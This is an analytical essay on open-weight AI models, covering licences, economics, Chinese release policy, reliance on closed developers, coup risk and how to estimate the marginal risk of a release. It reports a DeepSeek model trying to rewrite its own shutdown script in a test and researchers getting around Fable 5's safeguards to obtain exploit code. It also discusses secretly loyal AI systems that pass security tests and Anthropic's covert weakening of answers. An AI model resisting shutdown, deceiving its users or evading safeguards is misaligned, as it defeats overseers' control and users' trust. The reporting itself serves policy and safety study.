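Meta has plenty of money, but it has released weights less consistently than Ai2. After the first Llama leaked in 2023, Meta embraced open weights and published Llama 2 on the day it announced the model. The gap between announcement and release then grew, reaching 96 days for Llama 3.1 by RedMonk's count. Meta also announced a larger model, Behemoth, but never published its weights.

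Meta kept its next series closed when it launched Muse Spark in April 2026, calling the model "not suitable for open sourcing". In early August it announced that it would publish Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark, under a standard open-source licence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said around the time of Glimmer's release that the company was also preparing to open Muse Spark 1.2.

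It did so on 15 October, under the name Muse Spark Open. By then Meta had a newer version, Muse Spark 1.3, and a stronger model to sell, Muse Wonder, which it had introduced a few days earlier. Lambert ranked Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and level with the best models from OpenAI and Google.

Meta says that its licence has "limited commercial terms" and that many developers can use the model for free. Lambert lists the main conditions:

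- A product that uses the model must display the words "Built with Muse".
- A company that deploys the model and earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate licence.
- Every user must accept Meta's rules on acceptable use.
- The same terms cover altered versions of the model and anything the model produces.

The revenue limit comes to $240 million a year, twelve times the threshold in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3. Most start-ups earn less than the limit. The condition on outputs could matter more to a new developer, because developers commonly train new models on text generated by existing ones. Lambert thinks the terms don't make clear whether developers can safely do this with Muse Spark Open.

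He expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. Users may well get away with ignoring it, but a company that wants to build a business on the model has reason to hesitate. Meta has reversed its policy twice in a year, and the next version may have different terms or not be released at all.

### Why followers publish and leaders do not

The cost of training a competitive model is rising from millions of dollars to billions, according to Lambert in Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*. Companies that download the finished weights pay none of the development costs, which cover more than the final training run. After M4's initial training, MiniMax used another 20% as much computation on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. MiniMax says reinforcement learning and evaluation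 take up 30 to 40% of the computing power it uses for research and development.

Some companies give their models away, usually because of their position in the market. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, raised the obvious objection when he told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

Suppose a developer would make a profit P by keeping its model closed and a smaller profit Q by selling access to it after publishing the weights, when other companies can sell access too. Publishing also brings a benefit B, such as attention from customers, investors and job applicants. It makes commercial sense to publish if

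B > P − Q.

P is very large for the company with the best model, because customers who need the best have nowhere else to go. It is much smaller for a company in fifth place, since customers willing to pay for a closed model will mostly choose a better one. If publishing would cost the leader $8 billion and the fifth-place company $100 million, the same good publicity could justify release for the fifth-place company but not for the leader.

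Publishing doesn't reduce Q to zero. Lambert points out in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that Moonshot and Z.AI sell popular coding subscriptions even though anyone can download the models behind them. Most customers would rather pay for a cheap service than run a huge model themselves. Developers can also protect this income with a licence that requires large competitors to share their revenue, or by delaying the release of the weights so that they are briefly the only seller. RedMonk found that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American ones have often taken a hundred days or more. It suspects that the motive for delaying is now more often commercial than a concern for safety.

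Nvidia, IBM, Alibaba and Google sell chips, consulting or computing power to people who use free models. They have a steadier reason to publish than a start-up because their income rises with use of the model, whoever hosts it. By contrast, Meta's advertising profits can pay for free models, but its advertising business doesn't clearly need them, which may help explain why its policy keeps changing.

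In *Open Weight Durability*, machine-learning researcher James Betker thinks another reason to release models has weakened. Developers who released their models used to benefit from the tools that volunteers built around them. Now, he says, the leading models are so alike that the same tools work with nearly all of them, including closed ones, so a company can use the tools without releasing its own models.

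### Two gloomy forecasts and a busy autumn

In spring 2026 Lambert predicted that more and more companies would release small, specialised models, and fewer and fewer would release fully open models near the frontier. He thought only Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to be open, and expected the other companies to consolidate into a few. He thought financial pressure would probably reach the Chinese start-ups first, and that Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.AI would show signs of strain within a few years if they did not change strategy.

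Betker's view is bleaker because it concerns motives as well as money. Betker can "all but guarantee" that open-weight models do not pay for themselves at any company now releasing them. Betker attributes the releases to temporary conditions, namely too much investment in AI, OpenAI and Anthropic's lead over everyone else, the prestige of openness, and lax regulation. On this view, a Chinese laboratory would stop releasing its weights if it overtook Claude and GPT. Betker accepts that advocates of openness are sincere but suspects that they would cut back if closing their models became valuable enough. Meta's record supports this, since the company promoted openness when it was behind and withdrew when it seemed to be ahead.

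Autumn 2026 went better than either forecast might suggest. Within about a week, Meta published Muse Spark Open, Reflection announced Beam and Mistral announced Large 4. Lambert judged that the gap between the best American and Chinese open models had roughly halved. Moonshot also published Kimi K3.1 Pro after the model had outscored one of OpenAI's leading models, which is when Betker would expect a company to hesitate.

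Still, these releases don't refute the forecasts. Lambert had expected a strong model from Reflection that year and thought Meta might return to open weights. He was predicting what would happen over several years, once investors became less generous. Moonshot's release is better evidence against Betker, but Moonshot had not clearly taken the lead, because Anthropic's best model still ranked higher than GPT-6 Astra. Meta published the weaker model and withheld Muse Wonder, as Betker would predict.

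The two forecasts also concern different things. The number of companies that publish the weights of large models seems to have grown during 2026. Full openness, the part of the field Lambert expected to shrink, declined, at least near the frontier. By December, people who wanted to run a capable model privately had more choice than in January, but there was less reason to hope that published methods would produce new developers.

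### Whether free models help or starve new developers

A new company can adapt the weights of a free model to a particular trade, sell a service built on it and postpone the cost of training its own model. Thinking Machines charges customers for help with this adaptation, and several hosting companies sell access to models they did not build.

Such companies broaden the market, but most are not independent developers. If Moonshot stopped publishing, they could keep using its old models but would need another developer for new ones.

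Free models can also make it harder for new developers to enter the market. Suppose a start-up asks for a billion dollars to train a model that will be slightly worse than one its customers can already download. Investors have little reason to agree unless the start-up offers something the free model lacks, such as a different country of origin or better support. Each release gives existing companies a useful tool, but it also raises the standard that the next entrant must meet.

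Closed developers face the same pressure. According to RedMonk, using Kimi K3 costs about half as much as using Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and a third as much as using Fable 5. OpenAI and Anthropic need to grow rapidly to justify their valuations, even as cheaper models improve. If free models pushed prices down far enough, nobody would earn back the cost of training at the frontier, and open developers that learn from closed models' outputs would lose a source of progress. Lambert calls a related possibility, that open models overtake closed ones, "economically catastrophic" for the industry, though it might leave control over AI more stable.

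This argument is sound within limits, but most of the predicted effects had not appeared by late 2026. Reflection and Meta entered the market even though Chinese companies were already giving away better models. DeepSeek found investors for one of the largest private funding rounds any AI company has attempted, while publishing weights that any rival may sell. Customers still pay much more for the best closed models, so free ones have not removed the reward for being ahead.

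Betker's warning about overinvestment applies here, however. Investors may be paying for competition that customers' spending would not support. If investors cut funding, start-ups that give their models away will probably suffer before the leading closed companies do, because they have less income. The number of developers could then fall quickly even if people were using open models more than ever.

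### Sharing the bill

Lambert proposes a consortium in which companies that rely on open models jointly pay to train one. He developed the idea after talking to Percy Liang, the Stanford professor who leads Marin. Each member might pay a tenth of the cost of a frontier model, or a fiftieth if the consortium grew large enough. For a $1 billion model, that would be $100 million or $20 million each.

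Consortium members would pay much less than they would to train a model alone, but a company that stayed out would pay nothing and could still download the result. Lambert suggests giving members influence over the design, such as the size of the model, and early access so that they can build tools for it. A longer period of early access would give companies more reason to join, but everyone else would have to wait longer for the model. A consortium of 50 members would also have to satisfy 50 sets of needs, and Lambert admits his instinct is that the idea will fail, because training a good model takes a single, focused vision. He still expects companies' need for open models to overcome these problems eventually.

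Nvidia has started something similar with its Nemotron Coalition, which Lambert describes as an attempt to fund the approach from within one wealthy company. Nvidia bears most of the cost, so there is no need to persuade dozens of companies to pay. But the project would probably end if Nvidia left, whereas a consortium of 50 equal members could replace the 2% of its budget lost when one member left.

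Lambert gives three reasons why Nvidia might stop releasing its Nemotron models openly. Nemotron could become good enough to annoy Nvidia's biggest customers, which sell closed models. Those customers could start making their own chips, leaving Nvidia without the spare cash to fund Nemotron. Or Nemotron could succeed so well that Nvidia decided to keep its best models private and use its chips itself. Nvidia is also helping to fund Ai2's $152 million project, so a change of policy at Nvidia could weaken two of the main American alternatives at once.

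Governments have a better reason than any company to pay for a public good, but the sums so far vary widely. The Ai2 project's funding over five years is about an eightieth of what DeepSeek sought in one funding round. China's national fund is more than 50 times the size of the Ai2 project's funding, though it invests in several companies and doesn't fund only their open models. The Swiss consortium has shown that a smaller country can train a fully open model on public computers, but not that it can keep up with Moonshot.

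Governments could still achieve a lot without matching the frontier. They could pay for computing power at universities, where researchers would learn to train large models and publish how they did it. This would address the shortage of people and knowledge that Ai2's losses made worse. Governments could also fund a capable model that trailed the best by a year or two, which would be enough for many hospitals and schools. Either would be cheaper than trying to match the frontier, and the second would give users an alternative if companies stopped publishing their models.

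A state-funded developer would not be fully independent, since the government that paid for a model could also forbid its release. Having several public projects in different countries would reduce this risk. A commitment to release the model, made before anyone knew how valuable it would be, would also help. The commitment would exempt models that failed an independent safety test.

### New conditions in China

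The supply of near-frontier open weights depends heavily on decisions in China. None of the main Chinese developers had abandoned open weights by early December 2026, but several had become more careful.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot told users it had reduced the hacking data in the model's training before the release. MiniMax is holding back M4's weights until its evaluations finish. Alibaba has just published a new model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, but it is small.

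DeepSeek made the most significant change. On 3 December it published a policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights. Staff will test each candidate without the filters that protect DeepSeek's own service, then compare it with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the three resulting levels.

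| Level | How the model compares in an area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but behind the leading closed ones | Analysis against red lines, protective measures, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

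DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, and its policy allows it to publish even an L3 model. It cannot do so without the documented margin, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The policy sets no numerical limits, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal and product teams, among others, though it can invite outside experts, according to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell whether DeepSeek withheld a model because it was dangerous or because it was valuable. Under these rules, a developer can publish easily while it is behind but faces its strictest test when it catches up, which is also when Betker expects the commercial reasons for openness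 to disappear.

Some evidence supports the safety concern. About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in a test. ChinaTechNews gives the rate as 40% without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. Those safeguards do not come with the weights, so the result, though from only one test, is the kind of evidence that Tse and colleagues found missing when they left loss of control out of their framework.

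The Chinese government has not settled its position. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts had warned a change in regulation might be imminent. That month President Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source, and some observers took this as a firm commitment. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable in the same speech, and concludes that the authorities have not decided how to balance the two aims. Chinese companies have continued to publish open-weight models since then. If Beijing ordered them to stop, Meta would be the only near-frontier developer still releasing the weights of large models.

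## Whether open weights reduce dependence on a few developers

Supporters of open weights often say that releasing them spreads power. The July letter, which Microsoft (2026) signed and published, promises Americans "greater control over the technology they rely on". People who use a closed model depend on its developer for four things, and downloading open weights reduces some of these dependencies much more than others.

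| What users depend on | What the developer can do | What a downloaded copy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Continued service | Cut off access, by choice or because a government orders it | Removes the dependence for anyone who can run the model |
| Price | Raise it | Lets users run the model themselves or choose among competing hosts |
| What the model will do | Block, weaken or redirect requests | Lets users retrain the model, though they inherit habits from training data they cannot see |
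| The next model | Delay it, keep it private or limit who may use it | Very little |

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched off both models for everyone, including American customers.

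The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work and that other companies' models could do it too.

Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, such as Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order did not affect. People who wanted a model that no American order could take away could download Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 or, from 16 June, Z.AI's GLM-5.2. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5 and wrote the same demonstration. This does not show that Kimi K2.7 is an equal substitute, because Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could also write the demonstration. Nathan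 Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, had called Fable 5 a "remarkable leap" on nearly every relevant test, and people who needed that improvement could not get it from a downloadable model.

The suspension is therefore good evidence that a government can cut off a closed model overnight, but only weak evidence that open models can replace the best closed ones. Few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and most could return to the model they had used the week before. An order covering all of Anthropic's models, or every American developer's, would have done far more damage and made open weights far more useful. Foreign users have the most reason to want open weights, since the order targeted them.

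Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, while Fable 5 remained unavailable (Constantin, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, 2026). On 30 June, after 18 days of controls, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

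In return, Anthropic promised to give government evaluators expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but stops harmless coding requests more often. Customers regained access, with somewhat tighter limits on what they could do.

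The government could do the same again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes this as a risk to Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, tells AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Such checks would spare Americans from another such order, but they might also make the government more willing to issue one, since fewer Americans would complain.

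After Anthropic declined to sign the July letter, Constantin (2026) argued in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that the company had already made the letter's case on its own behalf. This is partly true, because Anthropic had argued that restricting a model achieves little if people can get the same abilities elsewhere. But it also wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. It objected to how the government had used its power, which a company can do without wanting to publish its weights.

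### Researchers and the limits on Fable 5

Before the government intervened, some researchers had already complained about losing access to Anthropic's best model. In the 319-page document that accompanied Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that the model would give deliberately weaker help with advanced AI development, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Anthropic would do this by altering the user's request, adjusting the model's internal signals or lightly retraining the model. Fable 5 openly passed risky questions about hacking and biology to Opus 4.8, but users would not know when it was giving weaker help with AI development.

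Anthropic estimated that its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Lambert called them "appalling". Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, warned that the limits would also hold back people developing AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

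Anthropic apologised within about a day and made the limits visible, but kept them in place. Fable 5 would now notify users when it passed a request to Opus 4.8. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports two reasons for the limits. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems, a restriction the company calls standard in the industry, and it did not want to help foreign adversaries improve their chips.

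The limit affects only 0.03% of traffic, but it falls on the few people who might build a rival model. Telling them about it ended the deception but did not restore the help. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, raises a broader objection in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). He accepts that many laboratory leaders are thoughtful people, but objects that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

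A researcher with a downloaded model avoids this problem but has to accept a less capable one. In June that could have been a poor trade even for someone Anthropic had restricted, because Opus 4.8 was itself a strong model and the limits did not affect most programming or machine-learning work.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter because building a more precise one first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It later consulted experts and rewrote the filter's rules to allow more harmless work. Biologists had to wait for Anthropic to do this. Open weights would have let them decide for themselves what the model could help with, but would have given the same choice to anyone who wanted help with a weapon.

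Users who download a model still inherit some of its developer's choices. James Landay of Stanford HAI raises a concern about whose values closed models carry, and it applies to open-weight models too, since their developers also chose the training data. Users can retrain an open-weight model, but they first have to notice what needs changing, which is hard when they cannot see the data.

### How far open weights hold down prices

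AI models are expensive to train but cheap to copy. The NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on communications policy, observes that a few companies tend to dominate markets for such goods, because successful companies can afford to make better products and drive out competitors. Open weights work against this by giving customers an alternative.

Suppose an open model can do a job for a price q, and a closed model does it better, by an amount that the customer values at d. The customer will pay for the closed model only if its price p satisfies

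p ≤ q + d.

If an open model costs $1 per job and a closed model's better result is worth $3 more to the customer, the closed developer can charge at most $4, even if the customer would have paid $50 with no alternative. The option to switch limits the price even if the customer never uses it. Karthik Ramakrishnan, whose company sells insurance for AI systems, calls this option a "credible right to exit" in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* (2026).

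In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, the developer Martin Alderson says he would be willing to pay ten times today's prices, and he fears that a few closed companies could charge that much if open models disappeared. Those companies would have an incentive to raise prices, but they also compete with one another, and prices would not rise that far unless they stopped competing.

This protection is limited because the inequality does not restrain what a developer charges for the extra quality, d. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at twice the price of its Opus models, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported in July that business customers kept paying the company's premium prices. Open weights can therefore protect people whose work an open model can already do, but they do much less for people who need the best model available.

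### Who trains the next model

Open weights let more people do research without relying on a few rich companies, according to CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University. If the licence permits, researchers can also use a downloaded model as an assistant for the kind of AI development that Anthropic restricts.

Users of open weights still can't train a near-frontier model, because they lack the computing power, data and methods. Landay points out that the main advances in the design of today's models came from published research that others could examine and build on. He wants universities to build and study leading systems themselves. That would do more to create new developers than releasing another set of weights.

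### What independence costs

A downloaded model ends reliance on a provider only if the user can run it. Willison (2026) ran a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on a laptop, but Kimi K3 is about a hundred times larger. People who rent a large open model from a hosting company still depend on that company, and a government can order it to stop. But they can move to another host and keep using the same model, which Fable 5's customers could not do.

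Licences give developers back some control over who can use their models. Moonshot can refuse to agree terms with a large cloud company, which leaves smaller customers with fewer hosts to choose from. This may barely affect a small firm with its own hardware, but a large company that needs the developer's permission still partly depends on the developer, even with the weights on its own machines.

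A copy also loses value as newer models appear. If the best open model trailed the frontier by six months when its developer stopped publishing, and nobody else took over, the gap would reach 18 months a year later. A hospital could keep using the old model to summarise patients' records for years, but a security team would be at risk much sooner because its opponents might have newer models. Downloading a model therefore protects users well against a sudden loss of service but poorly against a lasting end to releases.

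### From American companies to Chinese ones

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so people who turn to them to escape a few American companies may come to rely on a few Chinese ones. According to State of AI, open models make it easier for the rest of the world to adopt one country's AI technology. Landay thinks that if "open" only means downloadable, power will be just as concentrated, but in a different country.

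Open weights can make companies less dependent on a few developers for service and price. A company in Berlin that used Fable 5 in June needed the US government's permission every day. It could run Kimi K3 on its own machines without anyone's permission, and the Chinese government could not switch it off. Using both models would protect the company further, because neither government could cut off its whole supply.

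Landay's warning applies much more strongly to future models. If Beijing ordered its companies to stop publishing model weights, people who relied on Chinese models would keep their copies but lose the improvements they expected. Chinese models may also carry political bias or hidden faults, which outsiders can test for but never fully rule out.

### Whether open weights could prevent a coup

The lock-in that longtermists fear could begin with a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organisation Forethought, describes how this might happen. People who seize power today need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and others, who may refuse. AI that outperformed humans at most tasks could do their work instead, so a very small group, or even one person, might be able to seize power without them. Davidson, Finnveden and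 Hadshar think this could happen even in an established democracy.

They describe three ways it could come about. A head of state or military commander could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of an AI project could secretly train systems to be loyal to that person, so that military robots pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few people inside a company or government could keep exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, weapons design and strategy, and use those abilities to gain power until nobody could stop the group.

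Open weights most directly affect exclusive access. If many people have similar AI, a small group gains less from having it. Outsiders can also examine an open model for hidden loyalties, though this doesn't help if the army uses a different model that they can't inspect.

Open weights could make a coup easier for a leader who wants obedient AI. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply-chain risk", which limited defence contractors' use of its products. A developer that has published its weights cannot refuse in this way, because the government can download the model and train it to comply. A closed developer that the government depends on can therefore protect people from the government, although it is also dangerous for people to depend on such a developer.

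Lambert draws a different lesson from the same dispute. He thinks a technology this powerful will never stay under one private company's control, and that governments will eventually want either to control it themselves or to have it open. If so, a company's refusal offers only temporary protection, and openness is the safer of the two outcomes. But these may not be the only two, since laws could also limit what both companies and governments do with AI.

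Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI projects share their frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, enforce rules against misuse and check their systems for secret loyalties. They want governments to oversee these projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Publishing weights is one way to share a system, but a developer could instead give courts, legislators, independent auditors and rival companies access to its best model.

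Controlled sharing could spread the most important abilities more effectively than open release does now. Meta's release of Muse Spark Open, for example, left it with exclusive control of the stronger Muse Wonder. But whoever grants access can also withdraw it, perhaps just as a coup begins. Publishing the weights avoids this problem but gives dangerous abilities to everyone.

### An authoritarian state's own models

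Dario Amodei most fears an authoritarian government's own models, and he considers it "irrelevant" whether that government also publishes weights. This is a strong objection to the view that open weights would prevent every kind of lock-in. If an army had a secret model far ahead of all others, its opponents would gain little from downloading last year's open-weight model.

He is less clearly right about weaker authoritarian governments. A dictator whose country cannot train a frontier model could download one and use it to read citizens' messages, with no foreign company able to object. Open weights could also help the government's opponents, but the government would usually have more computing power and control the police.

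Amodei and the Forethought researchers also fear different groups. Amodei thinks China cannot overtake the United States without American chips. The chip controls he wants would make a foreign dictatorship less likely to dominate the world, but they would leave the most powerful AI with a few American companies and the US government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a coup could also begin within those companies or that government. Amodei runs one of the companies, which is a reason to want outside checks on them even if he is right about China.

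### Why a gap of a few months matters

An open-weight model that trails the frontier by a few months is often good enough for everyday purposes. With one, people can keep working if a provider cuts them off, refuse a large price rise for ordinary tasks, and change how the model behaves. The evidence for these modest claims is good, at least for users who can run the model or find a host.

The evidence that open weights would stop a small group from taking power permanently is much weaker. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely 15 weeks before the public could use any model of its class, and open models were further behind. The danger of such a delay depends on how quickly AI is improving. If the best systems double in some important ability every six months, a group with a six-month lead is twice as capable as everyone else. If AI sped up its own development and the doubling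 time fell to one month, the same lead would make the group 64 times as capable.

Open weights would be a useful check on power in the slower case, but might be almost no check in the faster one. They could still help earlier, by keeping more companies in business and more people able to understand and build AI, so that no group gained such a lead. That benefit depends on whether releases produce new developers, and so far they have produced many more users than developers.

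## How much risk one more release adds

Criminals would still have search engines, hacking tools and older AI models if a developer kept its new model private. The harm that people could do with the new model is therefore a poor measure of the harm that releasing it would cause. The developer needs to estimate how much more harm would occur if it released the model than if it kept it private. Researchers call this difference marginal risk.

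### The difference a release makes

Let H be a particular harm, such as a cyberattack that closes a country's hospitals for a week, and let T be a period, such as the next two years. The marginal risk of a release is

ΔP = P(H within T if the developer releases) − P(H within T if it does not).

An estimate of the risk a release adds has to specify the harm, because one release can make some harms more likely and others less likely. A model might help criminals break into hospital computer systems and also help hospitals find their own weaknesses, so the change in the probability of harm (ΔP) can be negative. The estimate also has to specify a period, because a model's effect changes as defenders adapt and stronger models appear.

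The two probabilities are for the same world with and without the release, not for the world before and after it. Attacks might increase in the months after a release because of a war or a better closed model rather than the release itself.

A release can raise the probability of a successful attack by increasing the number of attempts or by making each attempt more likely to succeed. As an invented example, suppose 200 groups would attempt an attack in a given year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The yearly risk is about 0.2%. If a release adds 50 groups and doubles every group's chance, the risk rises to about 0.5%, so the marginal risk is about 0.3 percentage points. Making the model expensive to run would mainly limit the number of groups, while removing the knowledge most useful to attackers would mainly limit each group's chance of success.

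### A method in six steps

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to study this difference, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Here are their six steps, applied to gangs that break into hospitals and demand a ransom:

1. **Identify the threat.** Say who would use the model, against whom and how. In this case, gangs would use it to write attack code.
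2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Find out how often gangs already do this with the tools they can buy and the people they can hire.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Backups, software updates and the police already stop some attacks, and would stop some that used the model.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Compare what gangs could achieve with the model with what they achieve already, given those defences.
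5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** If hospitals can find and repair the same flaws quickly, the added risk may not last.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Someone who disagrees can then see which assumption to challenge.

Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies of misuse had usually covered only some of these steps, which helped explain why researchers disagreed. For example, a study might show that a model can write convincing fraudulent emails, but not whether fraudsters were short of them. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research at the time was not enough to establish the marginal risk of open models.

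Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated. Zhang proposes describing each attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These details matter because a model might add nothing for a state laboratory with a year to work, but a great deal for a trained biologist working alone. Zhang wants evaluators to write down the attacker they are considering before testing, as medical researchers register their plans before a trial, so that nobody can choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results.

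### Choosing the baseline

The second probability in the definition depends on what attackers would have if the developer kept the model private. Zhang notes that evaluators struggle to agree on this baseline, and each candidate has a problem.

| Compare the new model with | How the comparison can mislead |
|---|---|
| Search engines and ordinary software | It blames the new model for what older AI models already made possible |
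| Open-weight models already published | It ignores help that attackers can get from closed models |
| Every existing model, open or closed | It counts closed models' abilities as available to attackers, although safeguards block much of their use |
| Models that others will soon publish | It relies on a forecast |

How much risk Z.AI's GLM-5.3 added depends on which model it is compared with. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.2 was already public, so by this comparison the release added a lot. Blanco's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview instead. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. By that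 measure, GLM-5.3 added nothing to what AI could already do.

The comparison with GLM-5.2 is more relevant to the decision to release than the one with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had let only selected organisations use. A model's abilities add to the baseline only to the extent that attackers can use them. The GLM-5.2 comparison still overstates the difference somewhat, since attackers could also try to get help from publicly available closed models.

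### How small increases compound

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is the one that Tse and colleagues raise, that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose, again with purely illustrative figures, that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1% and that each release raises it by a tenth of its current level. After n releases, the yearly risk is

r = 1% × 1.1ⁿ.

Ten releases raise the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1% to about 2.6%. The first adds 0.1 percentage points, and the tenth adds the most, about 0.24. A rule that allowed any release adding less than 0.25 points would therefore allow all ten, although together they add 1.6 points. Over a decade, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be just under 10% if the yearly risk stayed at 1%, and about 23% if it stayed at 2.6%.

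The definition of marginal risk still works here, because the ten increases sum exactly to the total. The mistake is to approve each increase and then leave it out of later assessments. A regulator could avoid this by fixing the baseline at a certain date and estimating how much risk all the releases since then had added in total. It could also limit that total, but then developers would have to agree on how to divide the allowance, and the first to release a model might use up most of it.

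The example also assumes that every release adds new risk and that defences stay the same, and both assumptions may be wrong. Five similar models published in the same month may add little more risk than one of them would. If better defences cut the yearly risk by a tenth after every release, ten releases would leave it at about 0.9%, slightly lower than at the start. The objection shows that somebody should keep track of the total risk, but not whether that total is rising.

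### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure the added risk before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues described the tests that year in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The models are now far behind the frontier, but the test design is still instructive.

The researchers acted as a well-funded attacker would. They trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at hacking and at biology relevant to weapons. They then tested those versions and compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and several open-weight models from other developers.

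OpenAI had already judged o3 below the level of danger that its own policy calls "High". If the altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was also below that level, whatever other developers had released. Comparing the altered model with other open-weight models instead showed how much the release would add to the abilities that anyone could already download.

The altered models performed worse than o3 overall, though sometimes by a narrow margin. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already public, did about as well. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open-weight models but would not substantially advance them, and it published the weights.

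OpenAI's tests are good evidence that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download in August 2025, because they examined what an attacker could turn the model into and compared it with real alternatives. They are weaker evidence that the model was safe. The best models came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of a human expert's score, and a test may not reveal differences between models that score near the top. Answering questions about laboratory problems is also different from solving them in a laboratory.

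The result also depended on how well OpenAI's researchers played the attacker. They had the money and skill to do it well, but someone might later find a better method. Such a test therefore gives only a minimum for how dangerous a model could be after modification. According to Zhang, David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the research institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that the available tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

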